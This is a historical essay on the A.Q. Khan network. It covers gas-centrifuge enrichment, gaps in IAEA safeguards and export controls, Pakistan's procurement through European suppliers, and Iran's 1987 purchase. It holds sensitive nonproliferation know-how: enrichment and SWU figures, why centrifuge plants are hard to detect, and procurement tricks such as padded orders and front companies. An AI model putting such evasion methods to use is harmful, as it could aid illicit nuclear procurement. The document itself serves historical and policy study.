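# The A.Q. Khan Network and the Limits of State-Centred Nonproliferation Controls

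## Centrifuges, inspections and export controls before 2003

Abdul Qadeer Khan (1936–2021) was a Pakistani metallurgist who built the plant that enriched uranium for his country's first nuclear weapons, then sold the technology to other governments. He had worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company, and copied its designs for the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that separates the lighter, fissile uranium-235 from the heavier uranium-238. From the 1980s to 2003, Khan and the engineers, traders and companies who worked with him (the Khan network) supplied three countries. Iran got its first centrifuge blueprints and parts in 1987. Libya received 20 assembled machines of an early Pakistani type, the P-1, in 1997 and later ordered 10,000 of the more advanced P-2. North Korea's purchases are less certain. The trade magazine Nuclear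 Engineering International relays a press report that Khan admitted sending designs, a few assembled machines and a list of the equipment needed to make thousands more. During these years the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, had safeguards agreements with Iran and Libya, and the main industrial countries had rules on exporting centrifuge equipment.

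### Why enrichment is the hard step

Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008) write in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* that making the fissile material is the most difficult part of building a nuclear weapon. A government can breed plutonium in a reactor or enrich uranium. Natural uranium contains 0.72 per cent uranium-235, while fuel for a typical power reactor needs about 3.5 per cent and a weapon about 90 per cent. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so most enrichment methods exploit the roughly one per cent difference in their mass.

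A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride, a compound of uranium and fluorine that is a gas at low pressure. The spinning throws the gas outwards, and the molecules containing uranium-238 concentrate slightly more near the wall, leaving the gas nearer the axis a little richer in uranium-235. A circulating flow along the length of the cylinder multiplies this effect, so that the lighter isotope gathers at one end and the heavier at the other. One pipe draws off the enriched product and another the depleted waste, or "tails". A machine's theoretical maximum output rises with the fourth power of the speed at its wall (in practice nearer the square), but only in proportion to its length. Centrifuge builders therefore look for strong, light materials, which is one reason export officials later took an interest in certain metals.

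In a single centrifuge, the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 in the product is only 1.2 to 1.5 times the ratio in the waste, and the machine handles only milligrams of gas per second. Engineers therefore pipe centrifuges together in a cascade, in parallel to process more gas and in series to raise the enrichment stage by stage. Even first-generation centrifuges need only 30 to 40 stages to reach weapons grade. The older method, gaseous diffusion, pushes the gas through porous barriers and needs far more stages, because the equivalent factor for each is at most 1.004.

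This difference also makes centrifuge plants easier for a government to hide. Diffusion plants run hundreds or thousands of large compressors and draw about 10,000 watts per square metre. Wood and colleagues estimate that a centrifuge plant draws about 160 watts per square metre, comparable to a food services building, which is too little for infrared imaging to pick out. The plant looks like any other light industrial building. Most of the pipes run below atmospheric pressure, so very little gas escapes, and instruments cannot detect the traces more than a few kilometres away. Inspectors therefore more or less need prior information about a plant's location to find it.

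Engineers measure enrichment capacity in separative work units, or SWU. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission explains the unit as the amount of effort needed to reach a given level of enrichment. It is a measure of sorting, expressed in kilograms, and not of energy. The physicist Paul Dirac supplied the formula:

SWU = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x/(1 − x)]

P, W and F are the masses of product, waste and feed, and each x is the fraction of uranium-235 in that stream. V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows as the material becomes purer in either one, so the sum measures how much the plant has separated them.

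A report for the Japanese government, described in Nuclear Engineering International, estimated that North Korea could make 60 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent by running 2,700 centrifuges for three years. Western officials who checked the estimate calculated that this would require about 4,000 separative work units (SWU) a year. That is roughly 1.5 SWU per machine per year, and about 200 SWU per kilogram of weapons-grade uranium. Western intelligence agencies put Pakistan's capacity at 9,000 to 15,000 SWU a year, which at 200 SWU per kilogram would yield 45 to 75 kilograms annually if the operators used all of it for weapons.

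Such figures are uncertain. Published estimates for the early machines range from about 1 to 5 SWU a year, and output also depends on how the centrifuges are connected. Wood and colleagues calculate that 5,904 P-1 centrifuges fed with natural uranium would make about 40 kilograms of weapons-grade material a year if the operators ran the product through the same cascades again, and more than 90 kilograms if they first rearranged part of the plant. These quantities are tiny by commercial standards. The World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* puts world capacity in 2022 at 61.5 million SWU a year, and the plant in the North Korean estimate would have needed less than 0.01 per cent of that.

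Most of the work of enrichment also comes early. Enriching uranium to 60 per cent takes over 90 per cent of the effort needed to reach weapons grade, according to Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, and even producing reactor fuel takes much of that effort. Wood and colleagues find that about 2,000 P-1 centrifuges starting from reactor-grade material can produce the 90 kilograms that would otherwise take nearly 6,000. A civil enrichment plant therefore has most of what a military one needs. Because power reactors need enriched fuel, governments could not simply ban centrifuges, so they built their controls around who had them and what material went through them.

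### The treaty, the inspectors and the lists

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in March 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to check that declared nuclear material does not go into weapons. Article III.2 bars members from supplying such states with nuclear material, or with equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making it, unless safeguards will cover the material concerned. Blackford (2005), in *Multilateral Nuclear Export Controls After the A.Q. Khan Network*, points out that the treaty does not require members to refuse a sale if safeguards apply. This leaves prevention to the inspectors.

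The inspectors' powers depended on a model agreement that the IAEA's board approved in 1971. The most useful account of it is *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning et al., 2010). The negotiators thought that obtaining nuclear material was the main obstacle to building a bomb, so they concentrated on counting it. They succeeded in this, since Rosenthal and colleagues know of no significant diversion of declared material under a treaty safeguards agreement.

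IAEA inspectors saw very little beyond the nuclear material a state had declared. Their routine access was limited to agreed "strategic points" inside declared facilities. A government did not have to declare a workshop that made centrifuge parts, because the workshop handled no uranium. It had to report a new enrichment plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so it could lawfully finish the building before reporting it. Exporters did not have to notify the IAEA when they shipped equipment, and they presumed that a treaty member would keep its promise to use the equipment under safeguards. The IAEA could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but its officials came to regard this as a confrontational step that needed a compelling case.

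Exporting governments meanwhile had to settle what "especially designed or prepared" meant. Fifteen of them began meeting in Vienna in 1971 under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger. In 1974 the IAEA published the result, known as the "trigger list" because exporting an item on it triggers the requirement for safeguards. The Zangger Committee's decisions were not binding under international law, but each member undertook to apply them through its own export legislation. The committee's official history, which appears in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Export Controls* (2026), dates the more detailed entries on centrifuge equipment to February 1984, more than eight years after Khan returned to Pakistan.

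India's nuclear test of 1974, which drew on Canadian and American technology supplied for peaceful use, led to a second body, the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Seven suppliers, including France, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, began meeting in London the next year. The group grew to fifteen members and in 1978 published guidelines with its own trigger list. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, draws on British archives to argue that the group was unfinished when it stopped meeting. France would not make sales conditional on "full-scope" safeguards, meaning inspection of all the buyer's nuclear activities and not just the imported item. The members also never seriously took up what British officials called "grey area" items, now usually called dual-use goods, such as machine tools, which have both ordinary and weapons uses.

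The full Nuclear Suppliers Group did not meet between September 1977 and March 1991. As early as 1976, Britain had information that Pakistan might be trying to buy inverters, electrical devices common in lifts and factories, some of which can also drive centrifuges. British officials had no forum in which to ask all the other suppliers to refuse, so controls on such goods spread slowly, one country at a time. Stewart thinks the group would probably have coordinated them if it had kept meeting. Perhaps it would have, but British trade officials worried in 1978 that controls on inverters would affect ordinary exports, and officials elsewhere probably shared their concern. In 1981 Britain proposed multilateral controls on centrifuge components to the Zangger Committee, whose mandate covered only specially designed nuclear equipment.

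### Iraq and the reforms of the 1990s

Iraq was a party to the treaty with a full safeguards agreement. IAEA inspectors visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha twice a year, but the declared areas covered little more than a quarter of the site. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA far wider powers, and inspectors began to find what Iraq had not declared. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), an account by one of the chief inspectors, describes how guards held a team at the gate of a military camp while two of its members climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Colleagues chased it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with enrichment equipment. In July, Iraq admitted to work on three enrichment methods, including the centrifuge, and to nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that the IAEA had no record of.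 By November, the inspectors had also established that a large, well-funded and very successful purchasing network had supplied the programme.

Much of this work was a plain violation, and some of it took place in buildings next to ones the inspectors regularly entered. But part of it was legal, which worried the IAEA's members more. Rosenthal and colleagues note that several large plants, including one at Al Furat for producing centrifuges, were well advanced but had no nuclear material yet, so Iraq had no firm obligation to report them. Iraq had also produced more than 100 tons of uranium concentrate at home, in a form too crude to fall under the normal reporting procedures.

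In the year before the war, other governments were tracking and intercepting Iraqi purchases for the centrifuge programme, but they did not tell the IAEA, whose inspectors could not see the trade themselves. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest that one reason was that evidence of a purchase did not identify a suspect building, and inspectors could not have acted without one. The customs and intelligence services that could see the trade had no right to carry out inspections.

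Iraq's dealings with centrifuge suppliers were also a warning. Engineers from a German firm in the Urenco programme had given Iraq centrifuge blueprints and know-how. Khan had made an offer too, but Iraq turned it down because it feared a sting operation.

In 1992 the IAEA's board began requiring governments to hand over design information on new plants much earlier. That April the Nuclear Suppliers Group, meeting in Warsaw, made full-scope safeguards a condition of new sales of trigger-list items to states without nuclear weapons. It also adopted a dual-use list of some 65 items, according to VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*. The group says in *Why were the NSG Part 2 Guidelines created?* that it did so because Iraq's clandestine programme had bought unlisted dual-use goods and used them to build listed ones. The reforms had other causes too. Stewart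 shows that most of the ideas dated from the 1970s, and that France's decision to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty had removed the old obstacle to full-scope safeguards.

The dual-use rules work differently from the trigger list. The buyer signs an end-user statement declaring what the item is for and where it will be. The exporting government then decides whether there is an "unacceptable risk" of diversion. If it refuses the sale, it informs the other members, who undertake not to approve the same kind of sale without first consulting the government that refused. This makes it harder for a buyer to turn to another member after a refusal, but each government still judges the risk alone, using whatever intelligence it has. Checks after delivery were rare. Blackford reports that, as of 2000, only the United States made them regularly.

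A control list can also miss goods that fall just outside its specifications. If it covers a metal above a certain strength, a buyer can order something slightly weaker. Some governments therefore added a catch-all control, which requires a licence for an unlisted item if the exporter knows or suspects a weapons use. The United States added its version after the discovery that Iraq had used low-grade dual-use goods to make missiles and chemical and biological weapons, according to *"Catch All" Controls*, a US government account. Germany applied the rule in 2003 to stop aluminium tubing from going to North Korea. The tubing fell below the strength on the suppliers' list, but German officials concluded that it would be used for centrifuge casings. For most of this period, however, catch-all controls were a matter of national law. No multilateral export-control group had one until the Australia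 Group, which deals with chemical and biological goods, adopted one in 2002, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. The Nuclear Suppliers Group followed in 2004, after the Khan network's exposure.

The largest change was the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in May 1997. A state that brings it into force must describe its wider nuclear activities, including making centrifuge rotors and assembling centrifuges, even where no uranium is present. It must also report its exports of trigger-list equipment. Inspectors gain access to every building on a nuclear site and can follow up questions elsewhere in the country. The board also accepted that they could take environmental samples outside declared facilities.

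The IAEA had once proposed that governments report both imports and exports and that inspectors verify them, but the negotiators' final text covers only exports and provides for no systematic verification. Rosenthal and colleagues stress that neither of its lists includes any dual-use items. Blackford reads the text more generously, arguing that a state that declares a rotor workshop has in effect disclosed the machine tools and special metals inside, though this assumes that the declaration is honest.

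### What the controls took for granted

All these rules assumed that the buyer would be a state whose declared facilities inspectors could watch, that the seller would be in a state that belonged to the supplier groups, and that officials would recognise a dangerous item when they saw it. By 2003, experience with Iraq had already led governments to abandon some of these assumptions.

Export controls had made the most progress on recognising dangerous shipments. The dual-use list covered goods that were not specifically nuclear, and a catch-all control goes further by applying to goods based on their customer and purpose. But an official can use a catch-all only if somebody has found out who the customer really is. Blackford doubts that many newer supplier states had the intelligence services or the will to do this.

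Confidence in safeguards on declared facilities had also weakened. In 1994 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed that a government should authorise a transfer only if satisfied that it would not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons, whatever the buyer's standing under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Additional Protocol gave inspectors the means to look for undeclared nuclear material and activities, but it bound only states that accepted it, and in July 2005 it was in force in only 69. Iran and Libya built up their secret programmes while subject only to the older safeguards.

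Export controls still largely assumed that sellers were in countries belonging to the supplier groups. Pakistan had joined neither the treaty nor any supplier group and, as Blackford notes, had made no explicit international commitment to control its exports. The United Arab Emirates was a centre of transshipment, in which goods pass through a third country where traders can change or hide their destination, and it had little clear obligation to examine the cargo. Malaysia had joined the treaty but not the groups, which it criticised as discriminatory. Blackford quotes a veteran of the dual-use negotiations as saying that any country with a machine tool shop could supply specially designed parts from the trigger list. Bringing such countries into the groups was awkward because many resented rules they had not helped write, while existing members, who made decisions by consensus, worried that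 a larger group would agree on less. Membership did not guarantee effective control either. The engineers who helped Iraq had worked in Germany, one of the seven founders of the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

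## Pakistan: how the designs and parts were obtained, 1972 to 1990

Pakistan's leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, secretly decided to seek nuclear weapons after India defeated his country in 1971. His government first sought plutonium and, according to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010), a collection of declassified American papers, opened talks with a French firm in 1973 about a plant to extract it from used reactor fuel. By the time France withdrew in 1978, Pakistan was well advanced with uranium enrichment, using knowledge that Khan had brought home from the Netherlands. Pakistan had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the IAEA had no general right to inspect what it built. Stopping an enrichment plant therefore depended on European secrecy about the centrifuge and on export controls over its parts.

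### Khan at FDO

Khan worked from 1972 to 1975 for FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that helped to develop centrifuges for Urenco. *Part 1*, the first post in an online series about Khan, summarises a British government file on what happened there. According to one passage in the file, FDO gave Khan secret Urenco papers because of a misunderstanding, although he was cleared only for "restricted" material. According to another, he was cleared to "secret", but without the approval of the joint commission of the three Urenco governments, which had to approve any employee from outside those countries. A security officer had to retire over the omission.

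Khan spent 16 days translating details of the German centrifuge that Urenco planned to produce at its plant in Almelo. He also spent several days in a part of the site known as the "brain box", and colleagues saw him in the production area with a writing pad. FDO let him take documents home, where his wife helped with the translation.

Better vetting might not have prevented this. Security clearances were designed to judge whether someone could be trusted with a state's secrets, not to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Officials nevertheless assumed that anyone with a clearance could be allowed to see centrifuge designs. The file also suggests that in the mid-1970s they may not have considered Pakistan likely to build a bomb.

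In the usual account, Khan stole the designs deliberately. Time's *Pakistan*, an early report, cites a Dutch official's statement that Khan used the German papers to compile a full list of the plant's suppliers and passed it to Islamabad. The British file, however, records no grounds for believing that he collected information for Pakistan between 1972 and 1974, and no sign that he took the job intending to do so. The post suggests that India's nuclear test of May 1974 may have changed Khan's mind, although the same writer had earlier written simply that he stole the technology.

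But the file also contains evidence of intent. Khan asked colleagues to photograph centrifuge drawings and offered some of these colleagues trips to Pakistan. After he left, he wrote to former contacts for more information. *Project Butter Factory* (Slijper, 2007), a study by a Dutch arms-trade campaigner, repeats a report that Khan wrote to Bhutto twice in 1974 to offer his services. The Dutch government's published inquiry of 1980 reached a weaker conclusion. As quoted in Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*, the investigators could not prove beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken or passed on secret data, though they found it plausible that Pakistan had gained through him.

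These accounts are compatible if Khan took the job in good faith and decided to help Pakistan later. In that case, no check at hiring could have found a plan, and only a continuing review of people with access might have noticed the change. FDO moved him off centrifuge work in 1975 after a series of suspicious incidents, one of them at a nuclear trade fair in Basel that October. He left for Pakistan around the end of the year. According to a complaint by the MP Tam Dalyell in Parliament (Hansard, 1980), the Dutch authorities did not warn Britain, their partner in Urenco, for four years.

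### The inverters from Emerson

Khan now knew how the machines worked and which firms made the parts. Pakistan set up a purchasing office, the Special Works Organisation, whose staff and agents bought from hundreds of companies in at least twenty countries, according to The Nation's *Pakistan's Bomb*. Few of these goods were obviously for nuclear use, and a firm could supply one component without seeing the rest of the plant.

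One early order for inverters went to the British arm of an American company, Emerson Electric. A centrifuge plant needs inverters to keep its machines at the right speed. They produce alternating current at an adjustable frequency, which sets the speed of the motors.

British officials suspected the purpose from the beginning. According to a British note enclosed with *UK Inquiry on Exports of Inverters to Pakistan* (Locke, 1978), a memorandum by a US State Department official, the British government learned in 1976 that Pakistan wanted Emerson's inverters for an ordnance factory in Rawalpindi. It had reasons to suspect a centrifuge plant but did nothing because it could find no legal power to prevent the sale. By March 1978 Emerson had a second enquiry, with a slightly different specification that made British experts more confident of their suspicion. The British asked whether Washington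 considered inverters to be on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's trigger list. Locke thought they might fall within the spirit of the list, if not its letter. He added that the United States had no information that Pakistan was working on centrifuges.

The gap in the law became public that July, when the Labour MP Frank Allaun asked about inverters that a German company, Team Industries, was buying for Pakistan. The energy secretary, Tony Benn, replied that equipment specially designed for centrifuges had not been controlled at the time but now was (Hansard, 1978). The new control did not cover inverters with many industrial uses, because they were not "specially designed" for centrifuges. The Pakistani embassy insisted that the order was for a textile mill. Allaun told the German television reporter Ernst Martin that the frequency was wrong for textiles and matched what Britain's atomic energy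 authority used.

Officials then argued over whether to control inverters by name. *Page 159 from FCO 372113* (2023), from an online archive's summary of the Foreign Office's papers on the dispute, records an official's objection that inverters had many ordinary uses, so licensing staff would have to investigate the end use of one sale after another. Several other countries also made them. If Britain refused, Pakistan would buy elsewhere after some delay, and a British firm would have broken its contract for nothing.

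Emerson, which had a £1.25 million contract for 12 large inverters, made a similar argument, summarised in pages 125-129 of the same file. It said Pakistan already had comparable machines from the earlier contract, full information on their design and engineers trained to maintain them. It added that an ordinary electronics manufacturer could copy them. The company had a commercial interest in saying this, but it was probably right. According to the National Security Archive's account of the period, the Pakistanis soon learned to make inverters themselves.

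The Foreign Office accepted much of this argument but still wanted to stop the order, because it thought delay might be the best outcome available. To prevent Pakistan from moving the purchase abroad, the Department of Industry listed the countries that could fill the order. A confidential note in the file proposed immediately approaching the governments of the most likely ones, both to prevent proliferation and to keep a foreign competitor from profiting from Britain's refusal.

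On 9 November 1978 ministers began requiring export licences for inverters of the relevant type and decided to refuse this sale, but part of the order had already left the port of Tilbury in August. An official reply preserved in the file described that consignment as a common power supply unrelated to the contract. In July 1979 Allaun, who said a third of the total order had been shipped, asked in Parliament why he had been told this when the shipment had proved relevant to the weapons programme (Hansard 1979). The minister, whose party had since taken office, said he could not account for a decision of the previous government.

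The new rule changed Emerson's behaviour. When the firm heard of another possible Pakistani order in 1980, it told the Department of Energy before accepting. Other countries were slower. The Wilson Center's *U.S. and British Combined to Delay Pakistani Nuclear Weapons Program in 1978-1981* describes how Britain asked other members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group to adopt similar controls. Washington had to press West Germany repeatedly before it halted exports of inverters. In November 1978, a West German diplomat answering a separate American request, mainly about the plutonium plant, was confident that his country's export controls were more than adequate, although Pakistan had already made large purchases there. Burr (2015), in *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985*, shows that American officials were still arguing with Turkey about inverters in 1984.

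The inverter request was part of a longer campaign in which the United States sent some 300 diplomatic protests and requests to supplier countries between November 1978 and August 1981. These messages stopped some important goods, including centrifuge rotors from Switzerland. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which prepared many of the messages, estimated that tighter controls had delayed enrichment by two years. The agency was judging its own work, and there is no independent measure to check its estimate against, but it did not claim to have stopped the programme.

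### Steel tubes and padded orders

In a comparable Dutch case, Van Doorne's Transmissie, a company in Tilburg, sent Pakistan 6,200 tubes of maraging steel, a very strong alloy suited to centrifuges, between November 1976 and September 1979. *The Khan Affair* (U.S. Embassy in The Hague, 1980) reports that the order came through Pakistan's embassy in Bonn. A Dutch official told the Americans that steel tubing did not generally need a licence, but that the government expected traders to recognise a possible nuclear use and apply for one. This resembled a catch-all control, except that it relied on exporters to comply voluntarily. The economics ministry said it had warned the company orally and in writing, but the company kept shipping.

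Customs officers at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport held about 300 tubes in September 1979 after finding that the shipping papers did not match the contents. Van Doorne's manager maintained that the tubes were very common and that his firm had done everything openly, but Slijper found that the management was convinced they were for centrifuges. When the case came to court in 1984, the company avoided conviction. The law required proof that the tubes had been specially developed for centrifuges, regardless of whether Pakistan would use them for that purpose, and prosecutors could not provide it.

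The authorities had also ignored a useful witness, Nico Zondag. His former employee Henk Slebos, a Dutch engineer who had studied with Khan and became one of his main suppliers, had asked him to treat a metal tube for a centrifuge. In April 1977 Zondag told a Urenco security officer about the request in front of officials from the economics ministry and the BVD, the Dutch internal security service. The BVD decided not to investigate Slebos further. Slebos took the work to a French firm that also supplied Urenco, where two visiting Urenco employees came across the tubes in February 1979.

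As governments became more watchful, Khan's buyers disguised what they wanted, for example by including it in a larger order. Lewis (2005), in *KRL Junk Orders*, relays findings by the journalist Mark Hibbs that Khan's laboratory asked German and Dutch firms for tubes in several lengths, though it had a use for only one. The extra tubes hid the sensitive ones and gave officials more to check. Once customs had cleared the first mixed shipments, the laboratory could order only the tubes it needed, because the exporter now had a record of harmless-looking deliveries.

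In 1981 Slebos set up a Swiss company that was only a postal address. It bought equipment from Philips and resold it to a cover firm in Islamabad. In 1983 he tried to send an American oscilloscope to Pakistan through Sharjah, and shipped related parts separately with another carrier. Customs intercepted the oscilloscope. A court sentenced Slebos to a year in prison, but an appeals court reduced this to a suspended sentence and a fine of 20,000 guilders, partly because prosecutors had not proved a nuclear use.

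A later refusal seems to have had the effect British officials feared in 1978. The Dutch government denied Slebos permission to supply a Japanese lathe to a fertiliser company in Rawalpindi, which it suspected of buying for the nuclear programme. Slebos's lawyer told the court that the same company had since bought two identical lathes directly from Japan without difficulty. Until 1992, the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not require its members to consult one another about refused sales of such goods.

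### What the Dutch knew, and Lubbers's claim

Slijper concludes that the Dutch did not lack information and that either they or the Americans were unwilling to act. Evidence from FDO supports the first conclusion. The company kept selling equipment to Pakistan after Khan left, with orders worth 1.3 million guilders in 1979, and its sales manager said he consulted the BVD before and after each visit. A former security agent at Almelo recalled reporting Khan's odd questions to The Hague and being told to leave the matter alone.

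In a radio interview reported in Expatica's *CIA asked us to let nuclear spy go* (2005), Ruud Lubbers, who was economics minister in 1975 and prime minister from 1982, said that the Dutch had held off from acting against Khan in 1975 and again in 1986 because the CIA wanted to learn more about his activities. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn quoted him as saying that the Americans' idea was "Let him go, we will follow him and get more information". Lubbers added that during the Cold War he had felt that Washington, not The Hague, had the final word on prosecuting Khan.

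An Amsterdam court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison in 1983, but an appeals court overturned the conviction because of procedural errors, and the government did not prosecute him again. In 2005 the judge in the first trial, Anita Leeser, told Dutch television that the court's file on Khan had disappeared. Dawn reported that she suspected someone had lost it on purpose, perhaps at the CIA's request, an inference she drew after hearing what Lubbers had said.

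Lubbers's claim that the CIA let Khan go in 1975 so that it could follow him is hard to reconcile with the American documents. If it were true, the agency's analysts should have been looking for a centrifuge programme. Yet Locke knew of none in March 1978, and a CIA study the next month assessed Pakistan's prospects almost entirely in terms of plutonium. The documents do not disprove his account, because a small group inside the agency could have kept the information to itself. But Lubbers was speaking from memory, and his account shifts the blame from his own government to the American one.

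Richard Barlow, a former CIA analyst who followed Pakistan's programme from the mid-1980s, remembers the relationship differently. He told Slijper that American officials constantly raised Slebos and Khan with the Dutch and found their inaction frustrating. Both men could be right if different parts of the US government wanted different things, as they plainly did in their dealings with Pakistan.

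### American aid and the war in Afghanistan

Until 1978 the American failure was largely a failure to detect. In 1974 intelligence analysts had recognised that a country might build a secret centrifuge plant, but they thought it highly unlikely that this could happen without their noticing. They expected Pakistan to use plutonium, and some accounts suggest they doubted it was competent to enrich uranium. On 26 April 1978 the CIA judged that even a very crude Pakistani device was probably many years away. Khan later said on Pakistani television that his centrifuges had first enriched uranium on 6 April that year (Aftergood, 2009, *A.Q. Khan Discusses Pakistan's Nuclear Program*). By then the British had suspected the centrifuge plant for nearly two years.

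By January 1979 American intelligence believed that Pakistan probably had all the critical technology and that export controls could only "marginally complicate" its work. This also created a legal problem, because the Symington Amendment of 1976 barred aid to countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty that acquired enrichment technology for weapons. In a State Department memorandum, *Mini-PRC Meeting on the Pakistan Nuclear Problem*, Saunders and Pickering (1979) treated the amendment itself as a difficulty, since cutting aid could weaken the American position in a turbulent region. President Jimmy Carter's administration nevertheless cut the aid that April.

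The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and Pakistan became the main route for American support to the Afghan resistance. President Jimmy Carter offered $400 million in assistance, which Pakistan's military ruler, Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, dismissed as "peanuts". In 1981 President Ronald Reagan's administration persuaded Congress to exempt Pakistan from the Symington Amendment for five years, subject to conditions. The Congressional Research Service puts American military and economic aid to Pakistan in the 1980s at about $600 million a year.

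The administration kept monitoring the nuclear programme and objecting to it. In 1982 it sent a former deputy director of the CIA to confront Zia with what the envoy called "incontrovertible intelligence" about Pakistani purchasing.

The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* notes that publicity about these purchases could have endangered the aid. In September 1984 Reagan wrote to Zia asking him to keep enrichment at or below five per cent, enough for reactor fuel. Kenneth Adelman, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted an explicit threat to end aid if Pakistan went further, but the letter did not contain one. Zia replied in November that Pakistan had no intention of making a nuclear device. By Khan's account, his laboratory had achieved 90 per cent enrichment by early 1983, and in December 1984 he told Zia that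 a weapon was ready.

Congress tried to force action in 1985 with two more laws. The Pressler Amendment required the president to certify each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. The Solarz Amendment required the United States to end aid to a government if it or its agents illegally sought American goods for a nuclear weapon.

The Solarz Amendment was tested in July 1987, when US authorities arrested Arshad Pervez, a Pakistani-born businessman based in Canada. He had tried to buy maraging steel and beryllium, a metal used in nuclear weapons, and had offered a customs official a bribe for an export licence. The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) documents the debate that followed. Adelman wanted to invoke the law because, he argued, Pakistan would take inaction as permission to continue.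 The State Department feared that invoking it would weaken Reagan's position in talks with Moscow over Afghanistan. When a senior American diplomat told Zia in August that Pakistan had enriched uranium above 90 per cent, Zia laughed off the charge.

A jury convicted Pervez on five of eight counts on 17 December, the same day Reagan certified that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device. Later that month, the State Department's intelligence bureau advised that the purchasing network could not exist without the Pakistani government's "approval, protection, and funding". In January 1988 Reagan accepted that the Solarz Amendment applied and then waived it on national security grounds. Pervez later won a new trial, pleaded no contest to a single charge over the beryllium, and left prison in April 1990.

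By this stage American officials knew what Pakistan was buying, who was buying it and roughly how far enrichment had gone, so detection was no longer the main obstacle. They also had a law written for such a case, but they put the war in Afghanistan ahead of enforcing it. The law's design made that choice easier. Representative James Leach, who favoured a partial cut in aid, argued that an all-or-nothing penalty made a waiver virtually inevitable.

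Greater resolve might still have failed to stop the programme. Reagan argued that aid gave Washington more influence than sanctions would. Pakistan's enrichment record weakens his argument, but Carter's aid cut of 1979 had not stopped the programme either. The head of Uranit, Urenco's German partner, told Martin that any country able to build a car could eventually build a primitive centrifuge, and that foreign parts only saved it time. Firmer action could more plausibly have raised the programme's cost and broken up its supply chain. Slebos, for example, was still trading with Pakistan in the 1990s.

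Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. In October 1990 President George H. W. Bush declined to make the yearly certification, and most American aid to Pakistan ended. By then, Khan had been selling centrifuge technology to Iran for three years.

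## Iran: centrifuge purchases undetected from 1987 to 2002

### From buying to selling

The drawings, suppliers and front companies that Khan had gathered for Pakistan were most of what he needed to become a seller. By the mid-1980s he also had surplus P-1 centrifuges, because Pakistan was replacing them with the P-2, whose steel rotor spins faster than the P-1's aluminium one. Laufer (2005), in *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology*, relays reports that Khan was by then ordering twice as many components as Pakistan needed. If so, he was building up stock for export as well as selling off old machines. Western intelligence services were watching his purchases but apparently assumed they were all for Pakistan.

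Albright and Hinderstein (2006), in *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts*, list profit and extra business for the foreign traders among the motives for the network's trade, alongside Khan's pan-Islamism and his hostility to Western controls. The Iraqi intelligence officers who received an offer in Khan's name in October 1990 thought he wanted money. Their memo on the meeting mentions a company he owned in Dubai, through which he could bring in whatever Iraq needed from Western Europe. Dubai suited this trade because its free zone had few meaningful controls on cargo and Khan's chief lieutenant, the Sri Lankan businessman B.S.A. Tahir, lived in the city.

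Khan's laboratory also began publishing technical papers on centrifuges in the late 1980s, with details that Western governments kept secret. Albright and Hinderstein suspect that these papers doubled as advertisements.

### The 1987 offer

Iran turned to the black market after losing its other suppliers. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2007), Iranian contracts worth around $10 billion with French, German, British and American firms fell through after the 1979 revolution. Later attempts to finish the nuclear power plant at Bushehr and to buy research reactors also failed. Iranian officials told inspectors that these failures led their government to decide in the mid-1980s to buy enrichment technology illicitly. They said the country needed energy. The IAEA replied that it could not yet judge the original purpose of parts of the programme.

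On 28 February 1987 the head of the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran, the government's nuclear agency, wrote to the prime minister about the plan and asked for full confidentiality. The prime minister endorsed it on 5 March.

In January 2005, Iran showed inspectors the only surviving record of the offer, a single handwritten page. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005) lists the items offered: a dismantled centrifuge with drawings and specifications, plans for a complete plant, materials for 2,000 centrifuges, workshop equipment, and the means to convert uranium back into metal and cast it. Iran said it had received only drawings, specifications and some components of one or two centrifuges, and had bought several other items on the page directly from other suppliers. Inspectors found this account consistent with their interviews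 of network members and with the information they had gathered on the purchases. As of November 2007, they did not know who had written the page.

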